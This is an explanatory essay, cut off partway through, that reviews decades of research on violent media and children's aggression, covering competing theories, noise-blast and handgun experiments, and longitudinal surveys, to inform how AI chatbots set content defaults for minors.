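# What the dispute over violent media and children teaches about AI content defaults for minors

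## The question and the concepts it needs

Chatbots write stories and play characters on request, and some of the people who ask are children. Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot to play their rival in a knife fight. The chatbot might play the scene in full, cut away from the wounds, offer a third-person story instead, or refuse. Nobody at the company reads the request before the chatbot replies, so the developer must decide in advance how it responds. Whether such a scene would harm a 14-year-old is a harder question. Psychologists were arguing about violent films, television and video games, and about sexual material, long before chatbots existed, and they still disagree. Much of the dispute is about how to measure aggression and how to interpret small effects.

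### Defaults, ratings and bans

A content default is what an AI system will produce for a user when nobody has changed a setting. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the document in which the maker of ChatGPT describes how its models should behave, has a similar notion. Defaults there are "overridable starting points", the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite the standing policy against abuse. Hard rules are another matter, because no user or developer can switch them off. OpenAI lists its extra safeguards for under-18s with the hard rules, which makes them close to a locked default: one that the minor cannot change, though a parent sometimes can. In December 2025, CDO Magazine reported, those safeguards included an instruction to avoid first-person violent roleplay with teenagers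 even when it is not graphic. (Roleplay here means an exchange in which the chatbot speaks as a character and the user takes part in the story.)

A ban forbids people to make or supply something and attaches a penalty. A default is milder, since an adult may still have access to the same scene, and the same teenager may still find it in a library book. A rating, milder still, labels a finished work and leaves the choice to parents and shops. According to Scientific American's *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence* (2026), the American rating system for games grew out of congressional hearings in the early 1990s, after the success of the very bloody *Mortal Kombat*, and has no legal force. Such ratings work poorly for chatbots because the text does not exist until the teenager asks for it, so no one can inspect it beforehand.

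A developer cannot avoid having a default. Even if a company writes no rule about violent roleplay, its model will respond in some way when a child asks for it.

### Aggression, violence and the claimed harms

The public worries mostly about violence, but most of the research measures aggression. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, define aggression as behavior directed at another person with the immediate intent to cause harm, where the aggressor believes that it will hurt and that the target wants to avoid it. A dentist who causes pain is therefore not aggressive. Violence is aggression that causes or aims at serious physical injury. In their example, a child who pushes another off a tricycle is being aggressive but not violent.

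A student in a laboratory who sends an opponent an unpleasantly loud noise also counts as aggressive. So a headline that a game "increases aggression" may be based entirely on noise blasts, which don't show whether the game increases stabbings. Serious violence is so rare that a study of a few hundred students would almost never detect a change in it.

Sexualized media need to be considered separately from violent media. The term covers media that have sexual content or present people mainly as sexual objects, from suggestive television to pornography. Some material is both sexual and violent, but the feared outcomes mostly differ, and a result about shooting games provides very little evidence about romantic roleplay.

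Critics make four main charges against violent and sexualized media. They say that violent media make children more aggressive and desensitize viewers, so that real violence bothers them less. Brad Bushman, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, told Scientific American that players "become numb to violent images". Critics also say that violent media frighten children, leaving some anxious or sleepless, and that sexualized media change what young people believe about sex and how and when they have it.

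### The General Aggression Model

Most researchers who expect violent media to raise aggression work from the General Aggression Model. Anderson and Bushman presented it as combining five narrower theories, including social learning theory (people learn aggression by watching others) and script theory (children store sequences of behavior and later act them out).

The model starts with a single episode, one turn in a social encounter. Its inputs are the person's traits, beliefs, attitudes and genetic predispositions, and features of the situation, such as an insult, pain, heat, a visible gun or a violent film just watched. These inputs change the person's internal state through thoughts, feelings and bodily arousal. A violent game works partly through thoughts, by activating a concept such as "gun". The activation spreads to related concepts in memory, such as "shoot" and "hurt", which then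 come to mind more easily for a while.

The next step is appraisal. If someone bumps into a teenager in a crowded room, the bump will probably feel like an attack if the teenager has been thinking aggressive thoughts, but like an accident if they have been thinking about how crowded the room is. People make this first interpretation automatically. They reconsider it if they have the time and mental capacity and find it both important and unsatisfying. Otherwise, they act on impulse. Reconsidering does not always calm people down, since it can bring back memories of old wrongs. The other person then reacts to what the teenager does, and that reaction becomes an input to the next episode.

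In the model, long-term effects come from repetition. Rehearsal strengthens aggressive beliefs, expectations and scripts until they run automatically, and familiarity dulls the emotional response. Anderson and Bushman give the example of a child who has watched several thousand television disputes end with a gun and therefore recalls that script easily. The child's social surroundings also change, as relations with teachers and gentler classmates worsen and other aggressive children take their place.

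Two predictions follow from the model. People whom an experimenter assigns to a violent game should behave more aggressively soon afterwards than people assigned to a nonviolent one, and heavy users should become more aggressive over the years than they otherwise would. The model does not make media the main cause of aggression. Anderson and Bushman thought provocation was perhaps the most important single cause, and Bushman was still saying so in 2026.

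### The catalyst model

The main rival theory is the catalyst model, which Ferguson, Rueda and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Violent Video Games and Aggression*. In this model, a genetic predisposition, stronger in males, produces an aggressive temperament in the child and then an aggressive personality in the adult, and family violence adds to the effect. Strain such as a divorce, money trouble or a court case supplies the immediate motive. Media play a role only at the end, as "stylistic catalysts". Someone already set on violence may copy a method from a game, but without the game "the violence would still occur in another form."

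On this account, randomly assigning people to play a violent game should not affect their aggression. Surveys should still show that aggressive teenagers play more violent games, because they seek such games out, but the link should disappear once researchers control for sex and family violence. Both models predict the raw correlation between violent games and aggression, so finding that correlation, the easiest result to get, doesn't show which model is right.

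Ferguson and colleagues also exaggerated when they accused the General Aggression Model of treating people as blank slates who acquire violence from a screen. Anderson and Bushman list genetic predispositions among the model's inputs, although they discuss how biology works only in a footnote. A fairer complaint would be that the model is hard to prove wrong because it has room for nearly every cause. *Paradigm Change in Aggression Research* (Ferguson and Dyck, 2012) argued for replacing it with diathesis-stress approaches, in which stress brings out a vulnerability the person already has.

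The catalyst model has its own weakness. It predicts that media have no effect, and a small, noisy study will often find "no significant difference" whether or not the true effect is zero. Ferguson and colleagues knew this and proposed checking the range of effects compatible with their data. This is the right remedy, but it only helps if that range is narrow.

The two camps may also be partly explaining different things. The General Aggression Model covers every kind of aggression, however minor. Ferguson's diagram is titled "The Catalyst Model of Violent Crime", although the 2008 paper also tests the idea on laboratory aggression. A game could make students choose slightly harsher noise blasts in a laboratory for ten minutes without changing the assault rate. If Anderson and Bushman are right, a developer who sets a stricter default slightly lowers aggression among many teenagers, but if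 Ferguson is right, the stricter default changes at most what a few already violent teenagers imitate.

### r, beta and d

Researchers report the strength of a relation as an effect size, and in this field they usually use one of three kinds. A researcher might give 1,000 thirteen-year-olds an aggression questionnaire and ask how many hours a week they play violent games. In this example, the standard deviation, a measure of how far children typically differ from the average, is 10 points for aggression and 5 hours for play.

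The correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no straight-line relation. If *r* is 0.10, a child who plays 5 hours more than another scores 1 point higher on average. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation that the two measures have in common, here 1 percent. The same correlation can be expressed by splitting the children at the midpoint on both measures. If scores are bell-shaped, about 53 in every 100 heavier players land in the more aggressive half, compared with 47 in every 100 lighter players.

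A standardized regression coefficient, or beta, measures the same relationship with other factors held constant. Boys may both play more and score higher, in which case part of that 1 point is not due to games. Adjusting for sex, family and earlier aggression might give a beta of only 0.05, or half a point.

Researchers usually report the result of an experiment as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Suppose a researcher assigns half the children to a violent game, and they score an average of 2 points higher than the rest on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. Then *d* is 0.20, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.10 when the groups are the same size.

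By convention, a correlation counts as "small" starting at 0.10. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth...*, used 0.10 as the minimum for an effect that matters in practice, and acknowledged that one of their peer reviewers would have set it as low as 0.04 and another as high as 0.2. Many estimates for violent games fall below 0.10, so a large part of the dispute is about where to set this minimum. An average effect also doesn't show how the effect is distributed among children. An average of one point per child could mean that every child moved by 1 point, or that one child in ten moved by 10 and the rest didn't move, and this difference should matter to a developer.

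### How a literature can mislead

Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that don't. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, then overestimates the effect because its sample is skewed. One check is to plot each study's result against its size. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so if those with weak results are missing, they probably weren't published.

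Analytic flexibility is the freedom to score or analyze the same data in many ways. In the noise-blast test, for example, participants believe they are playing a reaction-time game against an opponent, and they choose how loud a blast the opponent gets and how long it lasts. The researcher can then count loudness, length, both, the average, or only the blasts above 8 on a 10-point scale. Ferguson and colleagues cited five studies of violent games that had each scored the test differently. In one of them, by Anderson and Dill in 2000, they found that only one of four measures reached significance, and they calculated that it would not have done so after the usual correction for multiple tests. If each of four independent measures has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent, even if nobody cheats.

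Preregistration is the standard defense. Researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they analyze the data, so that readers can check whether they scored the blasts as promised. It also works for literature reviews, since reviewers make choices too. Drummond and colleagues preregistered their review, including the 0.10 line, which stopped them from moving the line afterwards but can't show that they drew it in the right place.

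### From comic books to chatbots

In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston compared children's appetite for radio and film crime dramas to a chronic alcoholic's appetite for drink. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to "many children's maladjustments", and restrictions on comics followed. A US task force on the media later named television violence as a major contributor to violence in American society. Concern then spread to video games. Players of *Death Race* (1976) ran over stick-figure "gremlins" with a car, and protesters reportedly dragged some of the machines out of arcades and burned them. *Mortal Kombat* and then *Grand Theft Auto III* (2001) followed, and lawsuits blamed the *Grand Theft Auto* series for real murders. Much of the worry has since shifted to phones and social media, and people now worry about chatbots too.

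Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, sees a four-stage pattern in most of this history. First, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology. Second, politicians benefit from the alarm and ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect children, so they start again with the same crude questions their predecessors asked about radio or television. Fourth, a newer technology arrives before they have usable answers, and everyone turns to that instead.

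This doesn't prove that the fears were false. People stopped worrying about radio although no one had established its effects, and a chatbot, unlike a comic book, answers the child and gives the child a part in the scene, which may matter. Orben complains that the research doesn't accumulate. That puts whoever has to set a rule in a difficult position. Orben is wary of the precautionary principle, which restricts a technology until its maker shows it to be harmless, because those who apply it often ignore the technology's benefits. But Orben also takes up technology scholar David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are clear, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

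## Laboratory experiments on violent media

An experiment can distinguish the General Aggression Model from the catalyst model better than a raw correlation can, at least for short-term effects. The researcher assigns games to players at random, so both groups should contain similar numbers of aggressive people. If one group then behaves more aggressively, the cause is either the game or chance.

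### The noise-blast experiment

The typical participant is a university student, whom the experimenter assigns to play a violent or a nonviolent game for a short time. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) reviewed the experiments in two major meta-analyses and found playing times from 4 minutes to 2 hours, with a median of 15 minutes.

Next comes the noise-blast contest, often of 25 rounds, in which the loser of each round hears the blast. In fact there is no opponent. A computer fixes the wins and losses, and the blasts the student receives, without regard to how the student plays. The task descends from a 1967 version with electric shocks, according to Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, who call it the most common laboratory measure of aggressive behavior. (CRTT stands for competitive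 reaction time task.)

Anderson and Dill used the noise-blast task in the second study of *Video games and aggressive thoughts, feelings, and behavior* (2000). They had 210 students play either *Wolfenstein 3D*, a shooting game, or *Myst*, a slow puzzle game. They measured the loudness and length of the noise blasts students set for an opponent, both after wins and after losses. Of these four scores, only length after a loss differed significantly between the two games.

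A student who has just lost a round has something to retaliate for, which was a reason to look at responses after losses. But retaliation should also show in loudness, and the groups did not differ significantly in loudness after a loss. Elson and colleagues point out that Anderson and Dill still wrote of a "convergence of findings", and the paper's abstract simply reports that the violent game increased aggressive behavior.

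The choice of games is also a problem. *Wolfenstein 3D* is faster than *Myst* as well as bloodier, so speed or excitement could explain a difference between their players. In *How much evidence is p > .05*, the psychologist Joseph Hilgard and colleagues recommend custom-built games, which let a researcher change the violence and keep the rest of the game the same.

Even when the games are perfectly matched, a loud blast is hard to interpret. A student might send one out of anger, to win, or to deter the opponent from sending another. In one of the experiments that Elson and colleagues reanalyzed, the outcome of the previous round and the opponent's last settings explained about a third of the variation in students' own settings. Much of the behavior was therefore tit for tat. Students may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect.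 Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because students who have just played a violent game for 15 minutes can guess more easily.

### Thirteen ways to score a blast

Elson and colleagues found that researchers had used at least 13 ways of turning the noise settings into an aggression score. Some used only the first blast, because nobody had provoked the student yet. Others multiplied loudness by length, or by the square root of length. The same few authors used several of these methods, changing from paper to paper and often giving no reason.

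An invented example shows why this matters. Four players each set the loudness of five blasts on the 10-point scale:

| Player | Game | Settings | Average | Blasts at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Violent | 1, 2, 2, 9, 9 | 4.6 | 2 |
| B | Violent | 2, 1, 3, 8, 10 | 4.8 | 2 |
| C | Nonviolent | 5, 6, 5, 6, 6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| D | Nonviolent | 6, 5, 7, 5, 6 | 5.8 | 0 |

Two correct calculations can lead researchers to opposite conclusions about whether the violent game made players more aggressive. Its players chose lower settings on average, 4.7 against 5.7, which suggests less aggression, but they also gave more of the loudest blasts, which suggests more.

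Something similar happened when Elson and colleagues applied the 13 scorings to data from a real experiment. In it, 84 people played *Unreal Tournament 3*, half with a grenade launcher and gory deaths and half with a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Elson and colleagues compared the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the version of the game had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

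The group that played the violent game sent more blasts at loudness levels of 8 or above (p < 0.001). It also sent more at levels 1 to 3 (p = 0.002), which nearly cancelled the first difference, so average loudness did not differ significantly between the groups. A researcher could have used this one data set to report that the game raised aggression, lowered it or had no effect.

Both of those p-values remain significant after correcting for 13 or 14 tests, so the gory version may really have changed how people played the contest. It seems to have made their choices more extreme in both directions, which is hard to describe as more or less aggressive. Elson and colleagues also rescored a larger experiment with 214 students, and the pattern did not reappear. None of the 13 scores was significant, and p was 0.72 for the loudest blasts.

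*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) defends the task on the grounds that its flexibility lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. This is a fair point about design, since a study of unprovoked aggression has good reason to use the first blast. But it answers the criticism only if the researcher chose the score before seeing the data, and without preregistration readers usually can't tell whether that happened. One significant noise-blast score from an older study is therefore weak evidence.

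### Children who find a handgun

Two experiments measured what children did with a real gun instead of using noise blasts. They come closer to the behavior parents fear than anything else in the laboratory literature.

In the first experiment, by Dillon and Bushman (2017), 104 children aged 8 to 12 came in pairs of friends or relatives. Each pair watched 20 minutes of *The Rocketeer* or *National Treasure*, either as released or with the guns edited out. The children then went to a room with toys and a real .38-caliber handgun in a drawer, which the researchers had modified so that it could not fire. Of the 52 pairs, 43 found the gun, and in 22 at least one child handled it, according to Scientific American's *Kids Who See Hollywood Gunplay More Likely to Pull the Trigger*. Seeing guns on screen made no apparent difference to whether children picked up the gun. Among those who did, the median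 time holding it was 53 seconds for children who had seen guns on screen and 11 seconds for the others.

Quartz's *Kids who see guns in movies* reported a median of 2.8 trigger pulls against 0.01. These figures are presumably estimates from a statistical model, since a simple count could not produce 0.01. One child pulled the trigger 26 times and another 35, according to Pacific Standard's *Kids Emulate Movie Characters Who Use Guns*, and the number of children was so small that two like these can greatly affect the result. Quartz noted that the gun-film group had many fewer girls, and boys pulled the trigger more. A critical article, Reason's *Reality Contradicts Study Linking Movie Guns to Fatal Firearm Accidents*, added that the difference in holding time was no longer significant after adjustment for other factors.

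In a second, larger experiment, Chang and Bushman (2019, *Effect of Exposure to Gun Violence in Video Games*) assigned pairs of children aged 8 to 12 to one of three versions of *Minecraft*: one with monsters and guns, one with monsters and swords, and one with neither. One child played for 20 minutes while the other watched. This time the playroom cabinet held two disabled 9-mm handguns, and assistants who did not know which version a pair had seen coded the playroom video. The analysis covered 220 children who found the guns.

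In the gun group 62 percent touched a handgun, compared with 57 percent in the sword group and 44 percent in the nonviolent group. That difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and neither were the differences in holding time and total trigger pulls. The fourth main outcome was how often a child pulled the trigger while pointing a gun at themselves or their partner. The gun group's rate was about 18 times that of the nonviolent group, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 153, so the study could barely estimate the size of the effect. When Chang and Bushman controlled for more factors, the estimate for guns fell to 7 and the estimate for swords rose to 12, although they had predicted that guns would be worse.

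Their discussion nevertheless opens by saying that the violent game made children more likely to touch a real gun and hold it longer.

The harder problem is that Chang and Bushman excluded two pairs of children as outliers. They removed one pair because its scores were more than five standard deviations from the mean, and the other because the coders found the children's behavior unusually aggressive. Hilgard reanalyzed the data in a blog post, *Comment on Chang & Bushman (2019)*, and reported that both pairs came from the nonviolent group, where the theory predicts the least gunplay. Even higher scores remained in the two violent groups. When Hilgard put the high-scoring pair back, none of the retested outcomes was significant.

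Hilgard also compared how many children in each group ever pulled the trigger with the gun pointed at someone, a cruder measure that a few extreme children can't distort. Thirteen children in the gun group did, 10 in the sword group and 6 in the nonviolent group. The exclusions had removed 4 of those 6, who made up two pairs. The p-value was 0.029 without them, 0.098 with either pair restored and 0.221 with both restored.

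Bushman replied that the coders' exclusion was legitimate, though not documented in advance, and that people could honestly disagree about the other exclusion. He said both decisions were made before anyone knew how they would affect the results. That may well be so, but the main finding still depends on four children. With all of them included, about 17 percent of the gun group and 8 percent of the nonviolent group aimed at someone and fired. The difference is in the predicted direction and would be alarming if it held up in a bigger sample.

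Chang and Bushman had registered the trial, which should have settled which children could be excluded. Hilgard found the registration vague, with no mention of removing children on a coder's advice. Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on violent video games*, complained that the registered plan omitted the statistical analysis and many of the paper's measures. He also objected to treating *Minecraft* as a violent game, a weaker criticism because a mild game should make an effect harder to find. Chang and Bushman themselves list the game's mildness as a limitation, since children rated the gun version only 1.5 for violence on a scale from 0 to 4.

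The journal, JAMA Network Open, published a correction, *Error in Results and in Table 3* (2019), four weeks after the paper. It relabels the medians, and the averages in one table, as adjusted figures. It does not address the exclusions or retract the paper.

Some children thought the guns were fake because they believed no researcher would leave a real one in a university laboratory. The room also contained Nerf guns and foam swords. If a child thought the handgun was another toy, pulling the trigger was pretend play. In that case, the experiment shows that children who have just seen a shooting game want to play at shooting, which is plausible but less worrying than a willingness to fire a real weapon at a friend.

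The handgun test can detect a strong influence. ISRA's *A 1-Minute Gun Safety Video Helped Preteen Children Be More Careful* describes a later experiment in which 39 percent of children who had seen a gun safety video touched a gun, compared with 67 percent of those who had seen a car safety video. Nine percent of the first group pulled the trigger, compared with 30 percent of the second. The comparison with the *Minecraft* experiment is rough because the samples differ, but one minute of advice seems to have changed what children did at least as much as 20 minutes of *Minecraft*, and the result is much clearer.

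### Null results and a two-month trial

Other experiments have found little or no effect. In *Brief use of a specific gun in a violent game*, Hilgard, Engelhardt and Bartholow (2016) had 176 students play a modified game with either an AR-15 rifle or a science-fiction weapon, in a strong or weak version. Which gun the students used had little effect on their opinions of the rifle or their interest in buying one. The experiment tested attitudes, so it doesn't contradict a finding about behavior.

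The most ambitious null result comes from Kühn and colleagues. They suspected that short experiments mostly pick up priming, the brief activation of aggressive thoughts. To avoid this, they recruited 90 adults aged 18 to 45 who had played few or no video games in the previous six months, and assigned them to three groups. One group was to play *Grand Theft Auto V* for at least half an hour a day over eight weeks, another was to play *The Sims 3*, a nonviolent game about running a household, and the third received no game. Participants took a long series of tests before the eight weeks, again at least a day after the last session, and once more two months later. Seventy-seven people remained at the second testing, by which point the *Grand Theft Auto* players had played for 35 hours on average.

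The battery measured 52 outcomes, covering aggression, empathy, sexist attitudes, impulsivity, mood and mental control. Kühn and colleagues compared the violent-game group with each of the other two groups over both the shorter and the longer period, for a total of 208 tests. About 10 of those should be significant by chance alone. Only three were, according to Medical Xpress' *Daily dose of violent video games* (2018). After correcting for the number of tests, Kühn and colleagues reported no significant changes.

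Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, mention this trial and a preregistered experiment by McCarthy and colleagues, which also found no significant effect. They give the standard reply from researchers who believe in the effect, which is that some such results are to be expected because the typical effect "is not large".

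If the true effect is *d* = 0.20, an experiment needs nearly 800 people for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. With 100 people, it would find the effect about one time in six. With 25 people per group, as in the two-month trial, a single test has roughly a 10 to 15 percent chance, and a strict correction for 208 tests cuts that to under 1 percent. A nonsignificant result on any one test in the trial is therefore weak evidence against an effect of this size.

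If *Grand Theft Auto* had worsened every outcome by 0.20 standard deviations, more than 20 of the trial's uncorrected tests should have been significant, but only three were. The outcomes overlap, so this count is less precise than it looks, but it makes broad harm of that size to adults less likely. The trial provides weaker evidence about aggression toward other people because none of its behavioral measures, which included completing words and coping with delays, gave participants a chance to hurt an opponent.

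If effects are this small, most experiments with 100 students should fail to detect them, yet many published experiments report an effect. The obvious possible explanations are that failed experiments went unpublished and that researchers could choose how to score their results. Reviewers have tried to correct pooled results for both.

In two studies outside the laboratory, Kersten and Greitemeyer asked habitual players to fill in questionnaires before and after gaming sessions for two weeks. Aggressive feelings tended to be higher after violent games in one study but were unrelated to the game's violence in the other. In both studies, players were in a better mood after playing, which may be why many of them believe that violent games reduce aggressive feelings.

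### From fifteen minutes to years

A well-run short experiment can show that a violent game changes what people do in the next few minutes. For a parent or a developer, the important question is what happens to a child over years, and answering it from a short experiment requires a theory. In the General Aggression Model, each episode is a rehearsal and the effects build up. Kühn and colleagues think priming fades within about five minutes and has no lasting effect. Both accounts are compatible with a louder noise blast at minute 16, so even a perfect noise-blast study could not distinguish between them.

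The comparison group is also a problem. About nine in ten of the children in Chang and Bushman's study had played *Minecraft* before, and 30 percent of the favorite games they listed were rated for players 17 and older. Twenty minutes in a laboratory adds very little to that. If years of violent games had already changed these children, the change would be present in all three groups and the experiment could not detect it.

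A two-month trial by Kühn and colleagues goes further, but it tested adults who rarely played video games. Ellwood (2021) reported in *Longitudinal study finds no evidence that violent video games lead to aggression* that the researchers accept that children need separate studies. A 28-year-old's habits may be much harder to shift than a 12-year-old's. Chang and Bushman could not ethically use a bloodier game for even 20 minutes, and no ethics board would approve the experiment that would settle the matter, which would assign some children to years of graphically violent media and others to none.

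## Surveys and long-term studies of young people

Since nobody can assign children to years of violent games, researchers mostly study the games children already play. A one-time survey can show whether heavy players of violent games are more aggressive than other children, but not whether the gaming or the aggression came first. In a longitudinal study, researchers return to the same children months or years later. They can then check whether children who played a lot of violent games at 12 were more aggressive at 13 than their aggression at 12 would predict. This helps show which came first, but heavy and light players may still differ in ways nobody measured.

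### Shared causes and overcontrol

Violent games and aggression can be correlated because a third factor, called a confounder, affects both. Sex is one example. *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2024) followed 3,010 Czech adolescents and found that boys played more violent games than girls (beta 0.41) and were more physically aggressive (0.27). These two differences alone would produce a correlation of about 0.11 between violent games and physical aggression (0.41 × 0.27), even if the games had no effect on aggression.

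Family conflict could also explain the link between violent games and aggression. A boy whose parents fight may hit classmates more often and also spend more evenings playing a shooting game in his room. In a University of Oregon dissertation, Grabow measured family conflict and community violence as well as media violence, and found a direct link between violent games and physical fights only among girls. Because the link appeared in only one sex, it could easily be due to chance.

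Aggression itself is the hardest confounder to deal with, because aggressive children may prefer violent games. Researchers usually control for it, but this can lead to overcontrol, which means holding constant something that is part of the effect. According to the General Aggression Model, violent games work by strengthening aggressive habits and feelings, so a researcher who compares only teenagers with equally aggressive habits has removed most of the predicted effect.

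Suppose a survey finds that an aggressive temperament correlates 0.2 with playing violent games and 0.5 with fighting, and that playing has no other connection to fighting. The correlation between playing and fighting is then 0.10, and it falls to zero after controlling for temperament. Zero is the right estimate of the games' effect if aggressive teenagers choose violent games, but 0.10 is right if the games made the teenagers aggressive. The survey data would be identical in both cases, so no statistical method could tell them apart without further information.

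Measuring aggression before the period of play reduces overcontrol, because the games a child plays at 13 can't have caused the child's aggression at 12. But games played at 11 might have, so controlling for aggression at 12 can still remove part of the games' effect.

### The British survey and its reanalysis

Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, tried to remove the flexibility they thought had inflated earlier results. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan and accepted it in principle before they had the data. In March 2018 they surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15, each with a parent or other carer. The carer answered first and then left the room.

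Carers rated five statements about the teenager's conduct in the past month, such as "Often fights with other children or bullies them". The teenagers named up to three games they had played most and gave the time they spent on each. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study checked whether each game had a violence badge from PEGI, the European rating system. The score for violent play counted only time on games with the badge, which averaged about two hours a day.

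This design avoids a weakness of surveys in which teenagers report both their use of violent games and their fights. A 14-year-old who exaggerates for fun will probably exaggerate both, which creates a correlation in the answers even if the two are unrelated.

Time spent in violent games correlated at 0.078 with carers' ratings of aggression. The planned analysis controlled for sex and for the teenagers' own questionnaire ratings of their physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. The link fell to 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.402 for this result and its table gives 0.688, but neither is close to significance. Przybylski and Weinstein were looking for an effect of 0.21, a figure they took from earlier research, and the whole interval was below it. They wrote that "the answer is no" to the question of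 whether violent play measurably affects real-world aggression.

*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025), a reanalysis published in the journal *Aggressive Behavior*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on the same teenagers. It objects to the measure of aggression, the statistical controls and the coding of violence in the games. Miles-Novelo (2022) had already made nearly the same argument about the same data in *Media effects research*, a dissertation with Craig Anderson on the committee.

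All three objections have some merit. The carers' scale measures conduct problems in general, covering temper, obedience, lying and stealing as well as fighting, and a teenager who steals from a shop isn't being aggressive in Anderson and Bushman's sense. Controlling for the four questionnaire scores is a clear case of possible overcontrol. One item reads "Given enough provocation, I may hit another person", which is close to what the study was trying to explain, and the physical aggression score correlated at 0.62 with the carers' ratings. Under the yes-or-no badge coding, a mild cartoon fight and *Grand Theft Auto V* count as equally violent.

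Miles-Novelo found the link between violent games and aggression after introducing new, more detailed violence ratings and statistics that corrected for overcontrol. Because both changed at once, the positive result alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

In Przybylski and Weinstein's published results, dropping every control raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.078. Then replacing the carers' ratings with the teenagers' own reports of physical aggression raises it to 0.108, and the other three self-reported scores give lower correlations. So with the original violence ratings, changing the controls and the outcome raises the correlation to about 0.11 at most. If the true correlation in these data is much stronger than that, the new violence ratings must account for the difference.

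Przybylski and Weinstein also tried a finer scale, which scored games from 0 to 3 by violence badge and age rating, and still found no association (beta −0.004). But they kept the four aggression scores as controls in that analysis, so it doesn't resolve the concerns of critics who object to both the coding and the controls.

The survey is fairly good evidence against a correlation of 0.20, at least with its original measures. By a rough calculation, even the raw correlation of 0.078 has a confidence interval of only about 0.01 to 0.15. But the survey can't distinguish a correlation of 0.08 from zero after adjustment, and it can't separate cause from preference, so "the answer is no" was too strong. The reanalysis can't separate cause from preference either, because better ratings of the games don't show whether the games came before the aggression.

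Two other correlations in the survey fit poorly with the view that violent content is to blame. Total time spent on games of any kind had a slightly stronger link with carers' ratings (0.111) than time spent on violent games. Teenagers who had played any violent game in the past month also received lower aggression ratings than those who had played none (−0.149). These are raw correlations with many possible explanations, but violent content doesn't seem to be an especially good predictor here.

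### Differences between children and changes within a child

With at least three rounds of data, called waves, researchers can separate two effects that are mixed together in a single survey. Between-person effects are differences in aggression between children who generally play more violent games and those who generally play fewer. Within-person effects are changes in one child's aggression when that child plays more violent games than usual.

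Most of these researchers use the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. "Panel" means that the same people answer repeatedly. The "random intercept" is each person's own stable level of gaming or aggression. "Cross-lagged" means that the model links gaming at one wave to aggression at the next, and aggression at one wave to gaming at the next.

Here are two invented children, with the violence of their games scored from 0 to 5 and their aggression from 1 to 5:

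| Child | Measure | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Game violence | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anna | Aggression | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Ben | Game violence | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | Aggression | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The first step is to find each child's usual level. On average, Ben's games are 3 points more violent than Anna's and he is 1 point more aggressive, so the between-person association is positive.

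The second step is to subtract each child's usual level from that child's scores. Anna's games are 1 point more violent than her usual level at wave 2 and 1 point less violent at wave 3. For Ben it is the other way around.

The third step is to compare each change in games with the change in aggression at the next wave. After the wave with more violent games than usual, Anna's aggression is 0.2 below her average. After the wave with less violent games, it is 0.2 above. Ben shows the same pattern. For both children, slightly less aggression follows more violent games, so the within-person association is negative even though the between-person one is positive.

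A researcher who ignored the usual levels and correlated games at each wave with aggression at the next would get about 0.69 from this table. That correlation arises only because Ben is high on both measures, but nearly anyone would read it as evidence of harm.

The real model estimates the usual levels instead of taking plain averages. It also allows a worse-than-usual period to carry over from one wave to the next and estimates the links in both directions at once.

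Comparing children with themselves over time removes confounders that stay the same, such as sex or a stable temperament, but not those that change. If a child's parents separate around the time of the second survey, the child may play more video games and fight more because of the separation. Surveys six months apart can also easily miss an effect that fades in a week.

With only two waves of data, researchers can't separate a young person's usual behavior from changes in it. They can control for earlier aggression, but one questionnaire measures it imperfectly, and some of what it misses may show up as an apparent effect of games. *Inconclusive longitudinal associations between violence exposure and adolescent conduct problems* comments on a two-wave study of 357 young people, which had concluded that exposure to violence was a risk factor for later conduct problems. The comment reports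 that alternative models gave conflicting results when fitted to data simulated to resemble that study's.

The within-person effect is the relevant one for a developer choosing a content default, because a default changes what a given child sees. The between-person difference may only show which children tend to ask for violent scenes.

### The Czech dispute

Lacko and colleagues surveyed their Czech adolescents four times, six months apart, between June 2021 and December 2022. The participants were aged 11 to 16 at the first wave. At each wave, they named up to three games. The researchers scored each game's violence from 0 to 5, using ratings from Common Sense Media, which reviews media for parents, or from two trained raters. Each participant's exposure was the score of their most violent game. The participants also reported their own physical and verbal aggression and empathy.

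Participants who generally played more violent games were also generally more aggressive. The between-person correlation was 0.24 for physical aggression and 0.12 for verbal aggression. The model adjusted the stable levels for sex and age, so something else probably explains most of this link, perhaps temperament or family, though years of earlier play could also explain it.

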